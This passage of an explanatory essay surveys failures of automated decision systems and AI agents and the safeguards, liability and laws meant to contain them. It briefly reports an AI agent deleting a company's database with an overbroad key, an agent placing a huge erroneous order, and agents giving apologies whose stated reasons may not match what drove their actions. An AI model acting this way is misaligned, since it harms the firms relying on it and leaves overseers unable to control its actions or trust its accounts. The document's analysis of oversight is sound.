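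Human review offered little protection. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that officials who received a flagged claim got no explanation of its score. The country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law in October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts for the affair, which had harmed tens of thousands of families. The government resigned the following month.

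### A sepsis alarm that few hospitals had tested

The Epic sepsis model, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, was meant to save lives by giving doctors an early warning of sepsis, and it left treatment decisions to them. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, although there was little independent evidence that it worked.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher score 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and Epic's own figures ranged from 76 to 83 per cent. At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent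 of sepsis cases. Only about 12 of every 100 flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had already recognised many of those cases.

Part of the gap came from what counted as a success. Epic had developed the model using billing records and the time doctors started treatment, so a warning that arrived after a doctor had begun to suspect sepsis could still count as a good prediction. In a later study at the same university, the model's predictions were about as good as chance when researchers counted only those made before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis.

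Feedback was missing here too, because a patient who deteriorates without an alert looks much like any other deteriorating patient, and no single ward sees enough cases to calculate a miss rate. Researchers needed thousands of records to find the problem. Epic released a reworked version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. That addresses the differences between hospitals, but each hospital still has to measure whether the new version warns doctors of anything they don't already know.

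### Insurers and the appeals that never come

Two American insurers face lawsuits over software involved in refusing claims. In both cases much remains unproven.

UnitedHealth's nH Predict uses records of earlier patients to estimate how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. A class action filed in November 2023 alleges that the company used these estimates to cut off payment against doctors' advice, and that managers told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the prediction. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only to help plan care, not to decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims and let others proceed, including breach of contract, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

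The lawsuit's best-known figure is a 90 per cent error rate, based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, so appeals alone can't establish the error rate for all refusals. Out of 10,000 refusals, there would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The overall error rate would be 0.18 per cent if the other 9,980 refusals were all correct, and 90 per cent if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

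In Michigan, the agency reversed 85 per cent of the findings that the software had made alone and nobody had appealed, so people there evidently had reasons other than guilt for not appealing. Patients recovering from a stroke may have similar reasons, but only a review of unappealed refusals would show how many were wrong.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. Automation increased over the same period, but that doesn't show that nH Predict caused the rise.

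Cigna's system, PxDx, is much simpler. It checks each claim against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for the diagnosis, and sends mismatches to a company doctor to refuse. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor could not have opened a patient's file in that time, so the doctor's signature added little beyond the appearance of a medical review.

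Cigna disputes that description and says PxDx is ordinary sorting software that speeds up payment. It also says that it reviews claims after treatment, so nobody goes without care, but patients can still be billed. A federal judge in California allowed part of a class action to continue in March 2025, again without deciding whether Cigna had done what the plaintiffs alleged.

A wrongful refusal saves an insurer money unless the patient appeals and wins. If the insurer refuses 1,000 valid claims worth $200 each and 5 per cent of patients appeal and win, it keeps $190,000. Even if the insurer doesn't intend this, a manager who compares two versions of the software by how much they save will tend to choose the one that wrongly refuses more claims.

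Public programmes can create similar incentives. In January 2026 the US government began a six-state trial in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments, and they earn a share of the spending they prevent. A clinician must review every refusal, so the trial's results will depend heavily on how much time and freedom those clinicians have.

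### The case for automating anyway

Human decisions about benefits and treatment are often slow and inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88 per cent. Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain the gap. A fixed rule would at least treat identical cases alike. Michigan's investigators also showed that involving a person doesn't guarantee a sound result.

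Some systems seem to help. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied another sepsis alarm, TREWS, in five hospitals. Among the sepsis patients it flagged, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the difference may partly reflect better care in general. But unlike the early evidence for Epic's model, their study tracked patients' outcomes after clinicians used the tool.

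Better data could also have prevented most of Robodebt's errors without bringing back the officers. Australia now uses employers' payroll records to help fill in recipients' income reports as their wages are paid. These records show what someone earned in each pay period, so there is no need to average their annual income.

### What changes when a language model decides

Officials already use language models to help with such decisions. Britain's Home Office tested one that summarises asylum interviews and reported in 2025 that it saved caseworkers 23 minutes per case. But 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the department removed those summaries from the trial. A caseworker can check a false statement against the transcript, but an omitted threat is harder to notice because the summary still reads as complete. In 2024 Nevada hired Google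 to build a system that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals for a human referee to check. In Michigan, claimants could hope that someone would look at the facts afresh on appeal, and appeals corrected the software's errors. If Nevada's referees tend to accept the drafts, appeals there would be a weaker safeguard.

These tools advise officials rather than replace them, and neither case shows a failure on the scale of Robodebt. But the older scandals are still relevant, because a language model can also produce 20,000 letters a week, an agency can still treat silence as agreement, and people without money, time or payslips will still find it hard to appeal.

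A general fault could be harder to prove in a language model than it was in Robodebt. Every Robodebt calculation used the same averaging rule, so once lawyers had shown that the rule could not prove a debt, hundreds of thousands of people benefited. A language model might find a debt in a set of payslips on one run but not on the next. A claimant could show that the decision in her case was wrong, but the agency could reply that it was an isolated mistake. To show a general fault, her lawyers would need thousands of decisions, or permission to run the system repeatedly on the same file.

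The agency could run that test itself before sending any letters. If it submitted 500 old cases ten times each and the outcome varied in 40 of them, it would know that at least 8 per cent of decisions depended partly on chance. As with the five water orders, the test would miss a mistake that the model made every time, such as averaging annual income.

Robodebt's notices didn't show how the department had calculated the debt, which made them hard to challenge but also made many people suspicious. A language model could instead write each recipient a clear and courteous letter that cites the relevant law and the correct annual income. The stated reasons might not be what produced the decision, as with the agents that apologised for deleting databases. The recipient might well pay, and an official checking the letter might approve it because of automation bias. The same technology could also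 help the recipient by explaining the rule in plain language, pointing out that her job ended in December and drafting her appeal. Whether that makes up for the more persuasive letters depends largely on whether anyone at the agency reads the appeal and has the authority to cancel the debt.

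## What limits the damage

A firm that can't make its software more accurate can still limit the damage each mistake does. It can set how much the software may spend, what its login can reach, how soon its decisions take effect, and which of them a person sees before they do. Some of these safeguards cost very little, but others cost as much as the staff the software replaced.

### Limits that work whatever the software decides

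The simplest limit is a spending cap. If the warehouse's purchasing system had refused any order above £5,000 from the agent, it would have stopped the order for 20,000 cases of water. But an agent that gets stuck and sends a £4,000 order 50 times in one night would still spend £200,000, because each order is within the limit. A second cap of £15,000 on the day's total would stop it after three orders, though genuine orders may also exceed that cap before a hot bank holiday and have to wait for the buyer. The Foley & Lardner lawyers on Mondaq also recommend limits on quantities and changes of route, and advise manufacturers to write all these limits into the vendor's contract.

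Spending caps don't catch mistakes that look like savings. Robodebt's false debts would have passed a spending cap because they appeared in the accounts as money recovered. A cap on the number of debt letters would have suited that scheme better, although officials who ignored warnings could also have raised it.

Narrow credentials limit the harm from a single action. If the key PocketOS's agent used had worked only for web domains, the agent could not have deleted the database with it. Engineers have to spend time working out which permissions each job needs, and they have to keep other keys out of the agent's reach. An agent will sometimes get stuck because it lacks a permission it needs.

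Delaying actions that are hard to reverse, such as a payment to a new bank account, gives people time to cancel them. A firm could hold the first payment to any changed account for 24 hours, though the wait may annoy the supplier. This works only if someone is likely to notice the mistake within the day. PocketOS would have noticed a pending deletion, but a firm fooled by a plausible false invoice would pay it a day later.

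Backups that the agent's login can't access limit data loss to the records added since the last copy. They can't recover money already sent or goods already dispatched.

Firms can also introduce new software in stages. If a company that handles 20,000 invoices a day gives a new version 1,000 of them, a fault that affects one invoice in ten should be obvious by the evening to anyone who checks, but a fault that affects one in 10,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing that day. A small trial also can't reveal problems that arise when every copy needs help at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

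### How limits have worked in stock markets

Most evidence for these limits comes from individual accidents. The evidence from stock markets is better, because American regulators have imposed hard limits on automated trading since the Flash Crash and researchers have studied some of their effects.

Brokers used to let some customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's own identity, with no checks. The SEC banned this "naked" access in November 2010, according to JD Supra. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to keep controls that systematically limit their financial exposure, help prevent erroneous orders, and enforce the broker's preset credit or capital limits. Because the rule covers every broker with direct access, none can win customers by offering a faster route without checks, which removes the kind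 of pressure that trapped the two freight firms at the port.

Compliance took work, and three industry groups asked for more time because some brokers still had to change their systems (SEC, 2011). The rule also didn't prevent Knight Capital's losses in 2012, because Knight had a limit but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. That case shows that a firm can fail to build the control, but not how well the control works once built. A blocked order causes no loss, so successes are much harder to count than failures.

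The evidence on trading pauses is better. NYSE's *LULD Plan* sets out the "limit up-limit down" rules, which keep each share's price within a band around its recent average. If a share has averaged $100 over the last five minutes and its band is 5 per cent, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

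On 24 August 2015, worries about China's economy led to heavy selling as American markets opened. Rules that pause trading after sharp price moves triggered more than 1,300 halts in hundreds of securities, some within a minute of trading starting or restarting, according to ICI, the trade body for investment funds. FactSet, summarising the SEC's analysis, reports that 60 per cent of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows, so the safeguard often interrupted the recovery.

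Many of the halted securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares but trade like a single share. Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that these pauses followed a surge in trading and the withdrawal of traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell. Exchanges made matters worse by responding in different ways, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016).

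One weakness was the starting price that the band is set around. A share that hasn't traded in the opening auction has no fresh price, and if the rule picks a poor substitute, ordinary trades fall outside the band. The exchanges later changed how they choose the starting price, and Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that the frequency of pauses then fell by more than 75 per cent. The fall was larger in the first half hour after the opening than later in the day, as we would expect if bad starting prices had caused many of the pauses.

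The warehouse could make the same mistake. Its system holds any order that differs by more than 25 per cent from the usual quantity. After a strike has emptied the shelves, last month's orders are a poor guide to what the shops need, and the limit would block the large order required to restock them.

A separate rule halts the whole share market after a 7 per cent fall, and it did so four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Critics of such rules fear a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before the halt and so bring it on. The evidence is mixed:

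- The MWCB Working Group, formed by the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended.
- WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that prices steadied after the halts and that traders tended to hold back just before them, which is the opposite of a magnet effect.
- The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold. It also quoted the New York Stock Exchange's report that the market had steadied near the 7 per cent mark on three of the four days.

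The two favourable studies come from organisations with an interest in the result, and nobody can know what would have happened on those days without the halts. On balance, the halts seem to have given people time to think without causing a panic. They also needed years of correction, so a firm should expect its first set of limits to block some things they shouldn't.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

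Fixed limits can't catch an ordinary-looking mistake, such as a £900 invoice that the firm has already paid. A human reviewer might, but only if the firm can choose which invoices to show them. The firm could ask the agent how confident it is and send the doubtful cases to the reviewer.

Good calibration isn't enough for this. Suppose agent A handles 1,000 invoices, assigns 90 per cent confidence to each, and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a reviewer choose which invoices to check. Agent B also gets 900 right, but assigns 99 per cent confidence to 800 invoices and 54 per cent to the other 200. It too is perfectly calibrated, with 8 errors in the first group and 92 in the second. The table shows the results if a person has time to review 200 invoices and catches every error in them.

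| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 100 |
| Errors among the 200 reviewed | About 20 | 92 |
| Errors that remain | About 80 | 8 |

The systems differ in discrimination, meaning that B's confidence is lower when it is wrong. A reviewer who caught only 60 per cent of errors would still stop about 55 of B's, compared with 12 of A's.

Calibration matters when the firm decides how many cases to review. If a review costs $1 and catches 60 per cent of errors, and an error costs $100, reviewing pays whenever the chance of an error is above about 1.7 per cent. The firm can tell from B's figures alone that the 200 doubtful invoices pass that test and the other 800 don't. If each error cost $1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.17 per cent and all 1,000 invoices would be worth reviewing. An agent that gave 80 and 70 per cent instead would still rank the invoices correctly,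 but the firm would need its own records to work out where to set the cutoff.

Deferral also makes a reviewer's attention less likely to fade. Nearly half the invoices in B's doubtful pile are wrong, so the reviewer finds errors often enough to have good reason to keep looking.

Real agents fall between A and B. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, an agent's confidence only partly predicted which tasks it had got wrong. A firm should therefore also send some cases to a person regardless of the agent's confidence, such as those involving a new supplier or a changed bank account.

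The organisation must also decide what happens when the system defers to a person and nobody answers. Waymo's cars waited in the road when the company's remote staff fell behind. An unpaid invoice can usually wait until Monday, but a hospital alert can't, so deferral is much safer in some jobs than in others.

### Asking a second model

Checking with a second model costs far less than paying a human reviewer, who may also get bored, but it can't expose mistakes that both models make. Suppose the firm holds any invoice on which the two disagree. If the first model makes 40 errors in 1,000 invoices and the second makes 20 of the same errors, the comparison exposes only the other 20, and the shared errors pass with approval from both models.

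Even this check, at five cents per invoice, saves money if an error costs more than $2.50, before counting the time staff spend on false alarms. But a manager who sees two models agree may remove the spending cap or the human reviewer.

A firm can make the second check less likely to repeat the first one's errors by giving it different information. Two models that read the same blurred invoice may misread the same digit, but a program that compares the invoice total with the delivery note will flag the mismatch.

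### Testing the people who check

Firms rarely know how many errors their reviewers miss, but they can find out by planting some. They put invoices with known faults into the ordinary queue, record how many the reviewer stops, and remove the rest before payment. Airport security services do something similar, using software to add a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real suitcase.

The reviewer who reads 100 invoices a day, of which one in 500 is wrong, meets about one error a week. If her firm plants one faulty invoice each day, she will have seen 50 planted errors after ten weeks. If she catches 30 of them, her catch rate is about 60 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 46 to 74. If she still catches 60 per cent after a year and 250 planted errors, the margin narrows to between 54 and 66. Planting also raises the number of errors she meets to about six a week, and the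 visual search experiments suggest that this alone should make her miss a smaller share.

The planted errors need to resemble the machine's mistakes as well as human ones, so some should be absurd errors on simple invoices. The firm should also count the good invoices the reviewer stops, since otherwise she could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It should tell staff that the tests exist. If she does badly, the firm should probably change her workload first. Anthropic ran a planted-error test of this kind with a dangerous command, which only about one in seven testers refused. That result was far more informative than the approval rate. But such tests can measure only the kinds of error that someone has thought to plant.

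Staff also need practice at the work itself. The firm could have clerks decide one invoice in 20 without seeing the machine's answer. This keeps their skills fresh and gives an independent measure of the machine's error rate. A clerk costs $4 per invoice and the machine five cents, so this adds about 20 cents to the average cost.

A manual fallback needs a plan and independent records as well as skilled people. Two buyers can't replace software that places thousands of orders a day, so the firm has to decide beforehand which products they handle first and which can run on a simple reorder rule. The buyers also need supplier contacts and recent stock figures that don't depend on the failed system. The car rental firms that used PocketOS had to reconstruct bookings from emails. A list of the next few days' bookings, saved elsewhere every evening, would have got them through the Saturday. The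 only convincing way to test a fallback is to switch the software off for a morning and see whether the orders go out.

### Who pays for the mistake

Firms have more reason to buy safeguards if they must pay for the harm their software does. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. A page the chatbot linked to stated the opposite, and Air Canada refused his refund request.

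Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the company hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The principle is sensible, but the case is a modest precedent. Business Law Today points out that the ruling isn't a court decision. Air Canada didn't disclose how the chatbot worked, and it may not have been a language model. The airline relied on contract terms without producing them, so a better-prepared company might do better. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and pursued the matter for 15 months, which few people would do for C$812.

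Courts have since begun to consider the vendor's responsibility too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected job applicant could proceed with discrimination claims against Workday, which supplies software for screening applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

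A business that buys an agent usually has a weaker claim against the vendor. Mondaq reports that standard contracts cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid, often one year's subscription, and exclude consequential losses such as surplus stock or lost production. If an agent that costs $50,000 a year buys $2 million of unwanted stock, the business can recover $50,000 at most and possibly nothing. It would also have to show whether the fault lay in the model, the data, the configuration or its own supervision. Detailed logs of the agent's decisions would help, so the lawyers advise buyers to insist on them and on a higher cap.

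Insurance may not cover the damage. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from general liability policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The insurer Berkley excludes any use of AI, not just generative AI, in some policies for directors and professional services. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. But a filing only allows an insurer to use the wording, and few policies seem to contain it so far.

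These exclusions could make insurance cover depend on the kind of software that caused the harm. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that includes systems that are trained on data and can create text, images or code. A forklift accident caused by an old fixed rule would probably remain insured, while the same accident caused by an AI agent might not.

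Cyber insurers have mostly moved the other way and now cover some AI failures explicitly. But *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, warns that a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder, and PocketOS had no intruder. Insurers also fear the shared failures that make a common system dangerous. The article quotes an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error.

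Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI agents. From January 2027, Cowbell will offer small American businesses a policy covering agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy has no claims record yet. If insurers eventually charge less to firms with spending caps and separate backups, their prices will be useful evidence of which safeguards work.

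### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but its main duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that decides who gets welfare benefits, but not software that orders bottled water. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them safely. Overseers are also expected to stay aware of automation bias, although awareness has done little to prevent it in experiments. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

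*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act fits agents poorly because its drafters had more predictable systems in mind. A stop button helps only if someone can tell when to press it, which is difficult when an agent works quickly or directs other agents. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and a sent payment has none. Responsibility is also split between the company that builds the system and the organisation that uses it. The company must design oversight measures but may know little about the underlying model. The organisation must assign competent people to watch the system but has no clear duty to put all of the company's measures in place.

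Another difficulty is that the Act categorises systems by their intended purpose, which can change quickly. A firm can buy an agent to answer emails and the next day tell it, in one paragraph, to rank job applicants. The criticism is strongest for duties that require people to understand an agent as it works. It is weaker for limits on permissions and spending, which hold whether or not anyone understands the agent. Lawmakers could require those limits more directly.

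From 1 July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer must discard the output if that person can't confirm it. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily", so employers and courts will have to work out what it means. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here!*.

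Requiring reviewers to corroborate a decision is better than requiring them only to sign it, because they have to look at something besides the system's conclusion. But the law lets them use the same data that the system used, so an error in an attendance record could affect both the decision and the review.

Illinois will require large AI developers to have their safety practices independently audited every year from 2028, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The rule covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use a very large amount of computing power to train their models. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for its law to apply. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors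 would have to make highly subjective judgements. That worry is reasonable while there are few agreed tests of safety, but regular audits may help to produce some.

The Illinois law mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone build weapons, and it doesn't cover ordinary business users, as National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* notes. An audit of the developer won't reveal that a customer gave its AI agent a login with too many permissions.

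### Do safeguards cancel the savings?

Firms delegate to save time and money, but safeguards take some of both. Gardhouse and colleagues note that close oversight can undermine an agent's main attraction, which is that it works without supervision. This is a sound objection to having a person read everything carefully, but a much weaker one to the other safeguards.

The table uses the earlier prices for the firm that saves $3.95 on each invoice it delegates. It is based on the assumptions that caps, narrow logins and separate backups cost $6,000 a year to maintain and that each planted error costs $4.

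| Yearly cost | 20,000 invoices | 2,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Caps, narrow logins, separate backups | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Second model checks every invoice | $1,000 | $100 |
| Person reviews the most doubtful 5% | $1,000 | $100 |
| Clerk decides one in 20 by hand | $3,950 | $395 |
| Planted errors, one for every 20 reviews | $200 | $20 |
| All safeguards | $12,150 | $6,615 |
| Saving before safeguards | $79,000 | $7,900 |

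The larger firm keeps about 85 per cent of its saving, but the smaller one keeps only about 16 per cent because most of the cost doesn't shrink with the number of invoices. Suppliers can solve much of that problem by building the limits into their products. When Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions by software, every customer got the protection without having to design it.

Safeguards are hardest to afford when a proper check takes as long as the original decision. An officer who reviews a benefit claim may have to read the whole file and phone an employer, which is the work the software was supposed to remove. If an agency can't afford that, much of its expected saving depends on leaving mistakes for recipients to find. It would do better to keep officers for disputed cases, or to get data that makes mistakes rarer, as Australia did with its payroll records.
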